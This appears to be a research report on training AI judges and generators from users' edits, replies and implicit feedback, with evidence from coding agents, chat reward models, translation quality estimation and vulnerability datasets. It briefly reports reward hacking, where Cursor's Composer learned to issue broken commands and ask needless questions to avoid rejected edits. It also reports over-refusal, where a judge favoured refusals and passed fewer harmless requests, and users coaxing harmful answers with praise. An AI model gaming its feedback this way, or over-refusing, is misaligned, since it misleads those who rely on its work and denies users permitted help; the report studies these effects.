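An AUC of 0.69 means that the judge scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success 31% of the time. As a filter, it would miss most failures. About 54% of the test segments were successes. The judge passed 87% of them, and 60% of everything it passed was a success. For every 100 segments, it would pass 78, including 31 of the 46 failures, and reject the other 15 failures along with 7 successes.

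Choosing among attempts at the same problem is easier, because the judge only has to score one of the good attempts highest. Suppose four of eight attempts are good, and the scores of good and bad attempts follow bell curves of equal width. A judge with an AUC of 0.69 would choose a good attempt about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. The OpenHands judge had an AUC of 0.62 on SWE-bench, so it would do so about 67% of the time.

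On problems where some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed, the judge picked a successful one 73.8% of the time, against 57.9% for random choice. A perfect judge would reach 100% on these problems, so this judge closed about 38% of the gap between random and perfect choice. Over all 500 problems, the gain was much smaller (77.8% against 73.2%), because on most of them the eight attempts all succeeded or all failed and the choice made no difference.

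Four of the eight attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5, both Anthropic models. When Wang and colleagues tested the judges on each model's attempts separately, the judge trained only on survival labels beat random choice by 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but fell 8.1 points below it on Opus's. The judge that also learned the features gained 3.9 points on Sonnet's attempts and 2.6 on Opus's. The researchers conclude that the judge trained on outcomes alone learned cues specific to one model.

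The features made the judge more reliable, but gains of 3 or 4 points are far below the 15 points it gained when choosing among four attempts from a mix of the two models. The comparison isn't exact because the sets of problems differ, but the judge may have learned partly to recognise the stronger model's work. If Opus solves more problems than Sonnet, a judge could do well by always choosing an Opus attempt, without finding any bugs. Comparing the judge with that rule would show how much the judge adds. A company that uses one generator would probably see gains closer to 3 or 4 points.

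Wang and colleagues also used the judge to stop early, accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5. This took 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight and beat random choice by 17.7 points. The result is hard to interpret because the judge trained only on benchmark data gained 12.9 points in the same test, even though it did worse than chance when choosing from eight attempts.

The judge was also used to pick training data for a generator. The generator solved 233 of the 500 problems before this training and 239 after training on the 3,673 segments that the judge rated highest. It solved 252 after training on the same number of segments whose code had fully survived, and 231 after training on random segments. The judge's choices were therefore only slightly better than random ones, and a developer who has real outcomes should use those to pick training data instead of the judge's ratings.

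The judge is at least fast. It takes about a second to assess a segment, while o3 takes 17 seconds to label the features. OpenHands has built the judge into its software, where users can set the score at which the agent stops trying.

### Judges trained on chat replies

Most chat conversations have no later event like a merge, so a developer has to infer the user's opinion from their next message. WildReward, by Peng and colleagues, is a judge trained this way. A language model sorted users' replies into five levels. The researchers removed the unclear ones, which left about 186,000 examples with four possible labels:

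1. The user rejects the answer.
2. The user points out an error.
3. The user engages with the answer, for example by asking a relevant follow-up question.
4. The user says they are satisfied.

Corrections mostly fall under the second label. The judge reads the conversation up to and including the answer, then estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This method, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the labels without assuming that the steps between them are equal. It also needs no preference pairs, since each answer has its own label.

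Peng and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter judge, WildReward, with eight reward models trained mainly on preference pairs. WildReward beat all eight on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge prefers the correct answer even when the wrong one has a more attractive style. It scored 69.7%, and the best rival scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0% and beat only one of the eight. WildReward also started from a newer language model than its rivals, so its training data may not fully explain its results.

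The gap between the judge's scores for two answers helps show when to trust its choice. On the normal part of RM-Bench, the judge picked the better answer 78.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 87% on the half of the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2. A company could accept those verdicts and send the closer pairs to a person.

The researchers also tested whether WildReward could separate good answers from bad ones across different conversations. On 948 conversations kept out of training, it had a much higher AUC than the reward models trained on pairs. However, the test labels came from the same automated procedure as the training labels, which gave WildReward an advantage.

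Some users complained when a model rightly refused their requests, and the researchers corrected 572 labels based on such complaints. This raised the rate at which the smaller version of WildReward preferred a justified refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also made the model favor refusals too often, and its accuracy on harmless requests fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

WildReward also helped train a generator. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 58.1 on six benchmarks before training, 60.4 after training against an older reward model, and 62.6 after training against WildReward. The generator wrote new answers throughout training and learned from those that WildReward scored highest and lowest. When the researchers instead collected all the answers in advance, the average rose only to 58.6. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on the content of users' feedback without a judge. This helped on short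 questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Learning from users who don't react

Many users neither reply nor edit, but may copy a good answer or simply leave. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train a judge on such behaviour. They assume that users copy an answer only if they like it and are in a situation where they would copy an answer they liked, so an answer that nobody copied could be good or bad.

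The method trains two models together. One estimates p, the probability that the user likes an answer, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user would copy an answer they liked. The probability that the user liked an answer they didn't copy is then p(1 − t)/(1 − pt), leaving out a small constant that stabilises training.

Suppose the chance p that an answer is good is 0.8, and users never copy bad answers. In casual conversation, where people rarely copy anything, the chance t that a user copies a good answer might be 0.1. An uncopied answer then has a 0.72/0.92, or 78%, chance of being good. If the user had asked for a formula to paste into a spreadsheet, t might be 0.9, and the chance falls to 0.08/0.28, or 29%. The judge learns from these probabilities, so not being copied counts heavily against the spreadsheet answer and hardly at all against the casual one.

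The same reasoning should work for edits, with the roles reversed. With an estimate of how often each kind of user fixes the faults they see, the judge would not treat every unedited draft as acceptable.

The logs show only whether both conditions held, so bad answers that people would have copied if they were better look the same as good answers that people don't copy. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the social media company Xiaohongshu, prove that their method is unbiased if it estimates these probabilities correctly, which is hard to do. They report that it learned accurate reward models on three public datasets, but those datasets contain explicit ratings, and the researchers simulated which answers users would react to. It is still unknown whether the method can recover the preferences of real users.

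### Training the generator on users' edits

A developer can also train the generator on corrections without a judge. Misra and colleagues analyse two ways of doing this, in which the generator either imitates the corrected texts or learns from pairs of original and corrected texts. They also analyse a third method, which they didn't test, that uses a separate model as a judge. The judge predicts the amount of editing, and the generator learns to minimise it.

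Their analysis shows why no method is always best. Imitation trains the generator to write like users' drafts after one round of editing. If users fix only some of the faults, more data won't make the generator's output ideal. Up to a constant, the remaining error can be as large as (1 − γ)D, where γ is the lowest chance that a user turns a draft into the ideal version, and D is how far the untrained generator is from ideal. If D is 0.5, (1 − γ)D is 0.05 when γ is 0.9 but 0.45 when γ is 0.1.

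Learning from pairs avoids that problem because even a partial fix is better than the original. But the pairs have to cover the kinds of output the generator might produce after training. Predicting the amount of editing works best when the untrained generator already produces nearly ideal output fairly often and the amount of editing follows a simple pattern.

Each simulated user had hidden preferences that depended on the type of article, such as a brief summary in bullet points, and the generator had to work them out from the edits. The experiments covered four settings, pairing summaries and emails with thorough and partial editors. Misra and colleagues measured each method's largest gap behind the best method in any setting, again in edits per word of output.

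| Method | Largest gap to the best method |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.74 |
| Imitating corrected texts | 0.58 |
| Learning from pairs | 0.87 |
| Both at once | 0.16 |
| Switching between trained generators | 0.16 |

Switching means keeping several trained generators and choosing one for each new task. The program picks the generator with the lowest value of C/N − α√(log t/N), where C is the total editing its outputs have needed, N is how many times the program has used it, t is the number of tasks so far, and α controls how much the program experiments. The subtracted term is larger for generators that have rarely been used, so the program keeps testing them until it has enough evidence. When the researchers replaced the simulated user with a different language model, the pattern was much the same. They leave testing with real people to future work.

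In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did use real people. They trained a generator for CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that suggests code as a developer types. More than 10,000 developers at Tencent Cloud used it each day, and each triggered an average of 273 suggestions.

Echo recovers the code that a developer ended up wanting, without asking them for feedback. When the assistant makes a suggestion, the software records the text before and after the cursor. It then tracks what appears between these two pieces of text until the developer edits either piece or moves to another file. A language model trims the result to the part that the assistant should have suggested at that moment. A separate check removes samples with mistakes, passwords or personal details.

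Dong and colleagues trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 samples to produce the trimmed code from the surrounding text. In some samples, the right suggestion was nothing. Over five months, as they improved the process, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Users outside the company accepted 25.01% of suggestions from the previous model and 37.55% from Echo's model.

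This is good evidence that records of everyday edits can improve a generator, but acceptance rates probably exaggerate the benefit. The assistant can raise its acceptance rate by staying silent when unsure or by offering shorter suggestions, and Echo's training covered both. The AI's share of all code rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.05% to 40.58% outside it. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the code a developer leaves behind may be a temporary workaround.

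Echo trains on the final code but discards the suggestion that the developer rejected or changed, which is the information a judge would need most. Someone with similar logs could keep both and train a judge on the pairs, though Echo's results don't indicate how good that judge would be.

### What companies report

Companies that sell AI code reviewers already learn from developers' reactions, though often without retraining the model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says its reviewer Bugbot writes rules based on reactions such as downvotes on its comments and whether developers acted on its reports. These rules become extra instructions for later reviews. The feature has been turned on in more than 110,000 code repositories and has produced more than 44,000 rules, or about 0.4 per repository. Those numbers show that the feature is popular, but not whether it made reviews more accurate.

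Atlassian gives its AI code reviewer past discussions between human reviewers, so it can draw on a team's earlier objections. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that writes code. Each review comment a developer accepts becomes a permanent rule that the agent checks before submitting new work. A company can add a written rule after a single correction, but a long list of rules may be hard for a model to follow, and it's hard to write a rule for a judgement that people can't explain.

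Developers' reactions to an AI code reviewer are also useful labels for improving it. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) sorted responses to more than 30,000 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and found that developers accepted 36.4% of the comments. The rest led to discussion or were rejected. A discussion may show that the developer didn't understand the comment or needed more evidence, so anyone training a judge shouldn't count that comment as a false alarm.

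Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' behaviour and can produce a new version every five hours. Composer is a generator, not a judge. According to daily.dev, which summarised Cursor's account, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, by issuing broken commands and by asking unnecessary questions instead of editing the code, since users can't reject an edit it never makes.

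## How reliable is a label taken from a correction?

The simplest way to label everyday outputs is to call them faulty if somebody changed them and sound if nobody did. But a good edit can produce a false label, and users can miss errors even when they have a stake in the result. The table shows five things that can happen to a quarterly report like the one in the earlier example, and the false label each one creates.

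| What happens | Example | False label |
|---|---|---|
| An edit of taste | The accountant changes "rose" to "increased" | A sound sentence counts as faulty |
| A changed request | The finance director asks for euros after the AI has finished the draft | A sound report counts as faulty |
| Tangled edits | One save corrects the total, reorders two paragraphs and updates the footer | The paragraphs and the footer count as faulty |
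| A fix that adds an error | The accountant means to type "$4.6m" but types "$4.5m" | A wrong figure counts as correct |
| An error left in place | Nobody checks the headcount in the last paragraph | A faulty paragraph counts as sound |

### What false labels do to a judge

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are wrong. People edit 200 of the wrong ones. They also edit 100 of the correct ones, either as a matter of taste or because they changed their request.

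| | Edited | Not edited |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 100 |
| Sound | 100 | 600 |

Labeling every edited output "wrong" gives a precision of 67%, because 200 of the 300 edited outputs are wrong. Recall is also 67%, because people edited 200 of the 300 wrong outputs.

Suppose a developer tests a perfect judge against these labels. The judge agrees with them on the 200 wrong outputs that people edited and the 600 sound ones they left alone, so its measured accuracy is only 80%. A useless judge that passes everything would score 70%. A judge that predicts exactly which outputs people edit would score 100%, even though it would be mistaken about 200 outputs.

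The perfect judge's AUC would be about 0.76, counting ties as half. The OpenHands judge's AUC of 0.69 on real use may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it looks, but determining how close requires knowing how noisy its labels were.

False labels can do less harm in training than in testing. In the example, people edit 67% of the wrong outputs and 14% of the sound ones. If the edits are random within each group, a judge trained to predict them will learn to score every wrong output 0.67 and every sound one 0.14. Any threshold between the two scores then separates wrong outputs from sound ones perfectly. The judge needs more examples than it would with clean labels, but it can end up more accurate than the labels it learned from.

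Corrections contain systematic bias as well as random noise, because people fix the errors that are easiest to see and rewrite phrases that annoy them. A judge trained on these edits can learn to flag annoying phrases and accept subtle errors, and more data of the same kind won't fix this.

### Why an unedited output is unlabelled

People may leave an output alone because they never read it, or because they read it and missed the error. Security researchers have a similar problem with code that nobody has reported as unsafe. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, point out that datasets usually label code "non-vulnerable" only because it lacks a "vulnerable" label. In one dataset, they found identical code with opposite labels, because an earlier copy had been counted as safe before developers discovered the flaw. They also cite earlier work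 that found at least twice as many of these hidden vulnerabilities as known ones.

Treating unedited outputs as unlabelled is therefore safer. Methods for learning from positive and unlabelled data are designed for this situation. Here, a "positive" example is one with a fault, the property the judge is meant to detect. The methods treat the unlabelled examples as a mixture of faulty and sound ones, and correct for the faulty share.

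To see how this works, set aside the 100 sound outputs that people edited. That leaves 200 known faulty outputs and 700 unlabelled ones, of which 100 are faulty. Let c be the share of faulty outputs that people edit, which is 200/300, or 2/3. If people are equally likely to catch every fault, then for any output

P(edited) = c × P(faulty)

A developer can train a judge to predict edits and then divide the judge's estimate by c. If c is 2/3 and the judge gives a draft a 40% chance of being edited, the draft has a 60% chance of being faulty (0.4 ÷ 2/3).

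Another method changes the loss. Counting all 700 unlabelled outputs as sound would teach the judge the wrong answer for 100 of them. The developer doesn't know which 100, but can use the 200 known faulty outputs as stand-ins, at half weight:

loss = Σ_unlabelled ℓ(sound) − ½ Σ_known faulty ℓ(sound) + 1½ Σ_known faulty ℓ(faulty)

Here ℓ(sound) is the loss on an output if its label is "sound", and ℓ(faulty) is the loss if its label is "faulty". The subtracted term roughly cancels the contribution of the 100 hidden faults, and the last term makes the 200 known faults count as 300. In general, the weights on these two terms are 1/c − 1 and 1/c.

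Both methods require an estimate of c, which a developer can get by having careful reviewers check a random sample of unedited outputs. In the example, one in seven unedited outputs is faulty. A sample of 100 would usually contain between 7 and 21 faulty ones, which would give an estimate of c between 0.58 and 0.80.

The assumption that people catch every fault equally often is harder to satisfy. An accountant is more likely to notice a missing currency sign than a wrong growth rate in a footnote, so the faults people catch poorly represent the ones they miss. A developer can estimate c separately for each kind of fault, but if people never catch a certain kind, its c is zero and reweighting can't recover those faults.

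### What translators' edits measured

Translation researchers who train judges on edits call the task quality estimation. A judge reads a sentence and its machine translation and predicts how good the translation is, without seeing a correct one. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a regular competition in quality estimation, which reached its tenth edition in 2021.

One of the competition's targets was HTER (human translation error rate, or human-mediated translation edit rate). *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) defines HTER as the number of edits divided by the number of words in the edited version. This is the editing score used earlier for the revenue correction.

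HTER was hard for judge models to predict. *Sentence-level quality estimation by predicting HTER as a multi-component metric* (2017) reports a correlation of 0.475 between predicted and actual HTER for its best German–English model, which means the predictions account for about 23% of the variation in HTER. The correlation for an English–German model was about 0.40.

Even a perfect prediction of HTER would have been a doubtful measure of quality. For *MLQE-PE*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected two kinds of label for the same translations. Professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100, and other people corrected it without seeing the ratings. Better translations should need fewer edits, so if the amount of editing were a good measure of quality, its correlation with the ratings would be close to −1. Across ten language pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.76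 for Romanian–English to −0.14 for English–Japanese, with a median of about −0.45.

In two of their English–Chinese examples, HTER and the average rating rank the translations in opposite order. One source sentence describes someone in a cage rubbing "the rusted bars", and the translation rendered "bars" as the word for a pub. Fixing it took little editing, so its HTER was 0.33, but its average rating was only 33. The other sentence was about two fighters who "rendered one another comatose". The translation was literal but kept the meaning, and its average rating was 73. The editor still rewrote so much of it that its HTER was 1.00. A judge trained on HTER would learn that the second translation was three times as bad as the first.

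The correlations are weak partly because ratings are noisy too, and because nearly all the English–German translations were good, which left little variation to measure. Ratings and HTER also agreed much more closely when averaged by language pair than on single sentences. English–German had the highest average rating (83) and the lowest average HTER (0.18), while Nepali–English had the lowest rating (37) and the highest HTER (0.66). A company could reasonably use the amount of editing to compare two generators over thousands of outputs, but shouldn't use it to label each output.

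Pass-or-fail labels would have been no better. Most translations in the dataset had at least one word or gap marked BAD, including nearly all the English–Chinese ones. Those would all have failed under the rule that an edited output is faulty, although the average rating for English–Chinese was 63, which the guidelines describe as understandable with typos or grammatical errors.

The method of comparing the texts produced some of the BAD marks. The instructions in WMT's 2021 *Shared Task* count a moved word as a deletion and an insertion, because trying to detect moves added noise of its own. The same method will mark a correct sentence as faulty if an accountant moves it to another paragraph.

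### Why the field moved to ratings and marked errors

Specia, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, report on a competition that still offered both targets. Teams submitted 725 systems for predicting ratings, compared with 163 for predicting HTER and 178 for predicting word labels. The organisers also added a task on critical errors, which are mistranslations that could have consequences for someone's health, safety, legal position or reputation, among other things. Three professional translators looked for five kinds:

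- added, missing or altered toxic language;
- a mistake that creates a health or safety risk;
- a wrong or missing name;
- a reversed negation or sentiment;
- a wrong number, date or unit.

A translation counted as critical if at least two of the three translators found a critical error in it. Between 9% and 28% of the training examples met this standard, depending on the language. The rate is high because the source texts were online comments, chosen partly for being likely to contain toxic language. Many of these errors would barely raise the HTER score, since a wrong dose or a missing "not" takes one edit to fix.

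*Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (de Souza, Eger and colleagues, 2022) introduced labels based on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) for three language pairs. In MQM, a professional translator marks each error and records its type and severity. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, compares edits with MQM labels using a Portuguese sentence that means "The best food in the world is Portuguese". The machine translation reads "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." Editing it changes "worst" to "best" and "are" to "is", and the two changes count equally. An MQM label marks "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error.

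By 2024, according to WMT's *Task description*, teams in the sentence-level task had to predict a rating or an MQM score. The most likely reason for the change is that, as with the revenue report, the amount of editing is a poor guide to whether a text is safe to use. The organisers didn't give up on edits, however, and De Souza and colleagues extended the collection of post-edited translations to new languages. For a developer with correction records, the translators' experience suggests keeping the edit as evidence of where to look and asking a person for the type and severity of the error.

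### What security fixes mislabelled

Software researchers applied the rule "edited means wrong" on a much larger scale. To train a model to find vulnerabilities, they collected commits that fixed them. When a commit changed a function (a named block of code), they labelled the old version vulnerable and the new version safe. They also labelled all unchanged functions safe.

Several groups later checked these labels by hand. *DiverseVul* (2023) counts a "vulnerable" label as correct only if a reader can recognise the flaw from that function alone. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, used the same method on more datasets, with three people checking 50 functions from each. Croft and colleagues checked 70 functions per dataset but used an easier test. They asked only whether the changed lines were related to the reported flaw, and they counted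 unclear cases as correct. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that passed each check.

| Dataset | Flaw recognisable in the function | Change relevant to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 80% |
| BigVul | 25% | 54% |
| D2A | not checked | 29% |
| CrossVul | 48% | not checked |
| CVEfixes | 52% | not checked |
| DiverseVul | 60% | not checked |
| SVEN | 94% | not checked |

The two columns differ so much for Devign and BigVul mainly because they measure different things. A label can correctly mark code that a developer had to change even if the vulnerability is elsewhere. Anyone building a judge for office work similarly has to decide whether it should predict which paragraphs will need changes or find errors. Most edits are correct labels for the first task, but many are wrong for the second.

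SVEN is accurate because people checked every function, but it has only about 1,600 functions. For Devign, people checked only whether each commit was about security. Devign then labelled every function in a security commit as vulnerable, so the human checks did little to make the final labels accurate.

Croft and colleagues sorted the false labels by cause. In BigVul, 47% came from commits that weren't fixes for the reported vulnerability. Another 28% came from tidying up after a fix, such as adjusting a function that called the repaired one, and 25% came from unrelated changes in the same commit. *DiverseVul* found that in four datasets, between 17% and 50% of the functions labelled vulnerable were unrelated to the vulnerability.

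The repaired versions can't always be trusted either. *R+R* (2025), a replication study, found incomplete repairs among the examples meant to teach a model what fixed code looks like. Ding and colleagues found functions that appear twice in BigVul, once labelled vulnerable and once labelled safe.

Ordinary bug fixes are just as tangled. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which four people labelled each of 289,904 changed lines from 3,498 bug-fixing commits. Only 17% to 32% of the changes repaired the bug, a range that reflects lines the labellers couldn't agree on. Most of the rest were changes to tests, documentation and other supporting material. In the files that make up the working program, the share was 66% to 87%. Leaving out the supporting files therefore removes most of the noise and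 has almost no downside. Ignoring changes to footers, formatting and page layout might do the same for reports.

### What the false labels did to the detectors

Croft and colleagues trained a detector on each dataset and tested it on the functions they had checked by hand. When they replaced the original labels with the corrected ones, precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A.

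The detectors' precision had to start at 100% because every function in the test was originally labelled "vulnerable". A detector that flagged functions at random would have lost 20, 46 and 71 points, matching the shares of false labels. The real detectors lost slightly more, so they evidently flagged mislabelled functions about as readily as vulnerable ones. This is what one would expect if they had learned to recognise code that gets changed in security fixes.

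Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, and found a much larger drop. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68% when they trained and tested it on BigVul, but 3% when they tested the same model on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul raised that score to only 18%.

Better labels explain only part of this drop. PrimeVul also has no duplicates, whereas 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training examples. Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, and its test code is newer than its training code. The comparison shows that the old scores were far too high, but not how much of the excess was due to false labels.

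PrimeVul includes a test well suited to judges trained on corrections. It pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, and a model gets credit only if it labels both correctly. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 did so for 2.3% of the pairs and called both versions safe in 88.3%. StarCoder2 is old now, and a current model may do much better. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) still uses the paired functions to compare newer detectors. A developer with correction records could run a similar test by checking whether a judge rejects the original report and accepts the corrected one.

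### Complaints in chat

A chat log adds another source of error, because somebody first has to decide whether a message is a complaint. Two of the researchers in Liu and colleagues' study labelled the same conversations and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on what kind it was. (Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) That is decent agreement, but even careful readers disagree about some messages.

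The language model, GPT-4o-mini, did much worse. With the improved instructions, it found 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained some. More than half of all the messages contained feedback, so flagging every message would also have been right more than half the time. A newer model would probably do better, but a developer should measure this before relying on automatic labels.

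Even a correctly identified reaction can be a bad label. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused, and others used praise to coax it into doing harmful tasks. A judge trained on this praise would learn to reward harmful answers.

Liu and colleagues trained generators to imitate praised answers and avoid criticised ones, with mixed results. On a benchmark of difficult questions, one small model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on feedback from one chat collection, and to 24.3 with feedback from another. A second model's score rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with the second collection but barely changed with the first.

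Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such feedback is useful, disputing the conclusion that it is too noisy. They took real users' complaints about model answers, kept only those that should apply to everyone, and had models revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. A large model resolved 89% of the complaints when it could read them and 70% when it couldn't, while a small model resolved 53% and 26%. They argue that earlier studies missed this benefit because their automated judges didn't recognise the better answers. In cases where the large model resolved the complaint only after reading it, a strong general-purpose judge preferred the successful revision 34% of the time.

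Their results on real complaints are less certain than those on planted errors. Another language model judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and its judgments agreed well with a person's on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). The researchers treat the real-complaint figures as approximate.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than you would expect from their titles. When Liu and colleagues trained on praise and criticism, they used only whether the user was pleased. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed more than half of the complaints and used the content of the rest. A developer who wants to train a judge on chat logs should probably follow Don-Yehiya and colleagues' approach.

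### Asking for reasons and smaller edits

A product can ask users to pick a reason code for each change. The best evidence that these codes would help comes from PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues labelled a function vulnerable if the public description of the vulnerability named the function, or if it named the file and the function was the only one changed in that file. When they checked 50 of these labels by hand, 92% were correct. But security experts wrote those descriptions, and reason codes may be less accurate when they come from users such as a busy accountant, who may click the first option.

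Developers can use the reasons people give for their edits to remove false alarms, but not to find missed errors, because nobody gives a reason for an edit they didn't make. Suppose that in the 1,000-output example, reason codes let the developer discard 80 of the 100 edits to sound outputs, but the developer also wrongly discards 20 of the 200 real corrections. The precision of the remaining labels rises from 67% to 90%, while recall falls from 67% to 60%.

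A developer who pays for edits can instead tell editors to change only what is wrong. This should reduce tangling and edits made for taste, but editors may follow the instruction too strictly and leave real faults unfixed. Asking them to list any faults they didn't fix would help.

Everyday users won't follow such an instruction, but a developer can keep only the records in which they changed one thing. Ding and colleagues tested a version of this rule, which labels a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function changed in a security fix, and found it was right 86% of the time. The gap between 86% and 92% is only three functions out of 50, so it is weak evidence about which rule is better. Keeping only single changes also removes errors that take several changes to fix. A judge trained on the remaining records may never learn that a wrong total also makes the chart and the summary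 wrong.

### Second reviewers

Another person can check whether an edit fixed a real fault. Herbold and colleagues estimate that a person mislabels about 7.9% of lines by accident. If three people label each line and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 1.8% of the time. But their mistakes aren't fully independent, because some lines are difficult for everyone. The labellers actively disagreed about 11% of all lines, and in working code they reached no agreement on 14.3%. Most of those disputes were about whether a change was part of the fix or unrelated to it, which a second reviewer of corrections also has to decide.

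When the three ratings of a translation differed by more than 30 points, Fomicheva and colleagues replaced the most extreme one with a new person's rating, and repeated this until the ratings were close enough. This makes labels more consistent, but it can also discard the rating of the one reviewer who noticed a serious error. If the judge is supposed to catch such errors, asking the outlier for an explanation before replacing their rating would be safer.

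In the 1,000-output example, one in three edited outputs has a false label, compared with one in seven unedited outputs, so reviewers fix more labels per hour by checking the edited ones. But checking only edited outputs leaves recall at 67%, so reviewers also have to check some unedited outputs. A random sample of the unedited outputs also provides the estimate of c.

### Letting a model sort the edits

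A language model can sort far more edits than people can. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CleanVul, a dataset in which a model scores each change from 0 to 4 by how likely it is to fix a vulnerability. The scores help to filter out changes that only edit tests or tidy code. *ReposVul* (2024) combines a language model's judgement with the results of automated code checkers. Three experienced researchers examined a sample of its labels and found 80% to 90% correct, depending on the programming language. That is far more accurate than most older datasets, and about as accurate as labels from Ding and colleagues' two rules.

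Office work can rarely be checked automatically the way code can, but a program can recalculate a growth rate or confirm that a quoted figure appears in the accounts. If the AI's figure fails such a check and the accountant's passes, the developer can be fairly confident that the edit fixed an error.

A person who checked the model that sorted complaints for Don-Yehiya and colleagues rejected only 7.3% of its decisions.

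A model used to sort corrections may be least reliable on the ones that a judge most needs to learn from. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a large model pairs of revisions in which only one fixed a planted error. The model picked the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could also fix the error unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it needed a hint to fix it. If the same model sorted corrections, it would be more likely to dismiss a real fix as a matter of taste when it couldn't have found the error itself.

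People should therefore check a random sample of the edits that the model discards and some of those it keeps. A person should also review any edit that changes a number, a name or a "not", whatever the model decides. A simple program can find these edits, which correspond to three of the five kinds of critical error that WMT's translators looked for.

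## How many corrections are needed?

For one kind of work, a developer can probably train a useful judge on 1,000 to 10,000 good corrections. Testing the judge on rare failures can take far more outputs than that. The training estimate is rough because the published learning curves are for preference pairs, not corrections.

The table compares datasets that researchers have used to train judges, including three not mentioned earlier in this report. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of maths solutions in which people labelled individual steps. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) made preference pairs from votes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) filtered public preference data.

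| Dataset | Items | Label | Source of the label | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | About 750,000 solutions to 7,500 problems | Right or wrong answer | Answer key | School maths |
| PRM800K | 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions | Correct, neutral or incorrect | Paid labellers | Harder maths |
| LAMP | 1,000 edited paragraphs | Better version, quality scores | Edits by hired creative writers | Prose |
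| NVIDIA's edit preferences | 3,274 answers, each with a good and a bad edit | Better version | Paid annotators | General and science questions |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 pairs | Better answer | Preference data, with human critiques for 12,000 pairs | Chat |
| WildReward | About 186,000 answers | Four levels of satisfaction | A language model reading users' replies | Chat |
| OpenHands | 150,290 segments | 24 features, and code survival for 4,266 | o3 and version control | Coding |
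| WorldPM | 15 million pairs | Answer with more net votes | Forum users | Questions and answers |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million pairs | Better answer | Language models guided by human labels | Mixed |

These sizes can't be compared directly, mainly because many of the items aren't independent. PRM800K's 800,000 labels cover only 12,000 problems, about 67 per problem, while LAMP's 1,000 edits cover 1,000 different paragraphs. The labels also differ in how much work they take and how often they are wrong. Marking one line of algebra is much quicker than editing a paragraph, and people vote on a forum less carefully than they do either. The judges also started from different language models, some of which had already learned much more about the task.

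### What the learning curves show

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. They then used each small model for best-of-n selection from up to 8,192 answers and recorded the best result it achieved, as scored by the large model. The improvement over a random answer closely followed this curve:

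gain = a + b√(log M)

M is the number of comparisons, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve rises very slowly. √(ln M) is 2.53 at 600 comparisons and 3.55 at 300,000. It reaches the midpoint, 3.04, at about 10,000 comparisons, so the second half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 takes about 290,000 more comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues explain that M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and that the best of k random draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 ln k) standard deviations above average. That limit is 3.0 for 100 draws and only 4.3 for 10,000.

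The experiment used 300 comparisons for every request, so 10,000 comparisons covered only about 34 requests. Ten thousand corrections of different drafts would be much more varied. The curve also shows the quality of the selected answers, not accuracy at finding faults.

*WorldPM* gives a rougher picture with real preference data. Wang and colleagues trained judges with 7 and 72 billion parameters on three public datasets of very different sizes, with and without first training them on the 15 million forum pairs. The table averages the 18 accuracy scores they report for each judge.

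| Preference pairs | 7B | 7B, forum votes first | 72B | 72B, forum votes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
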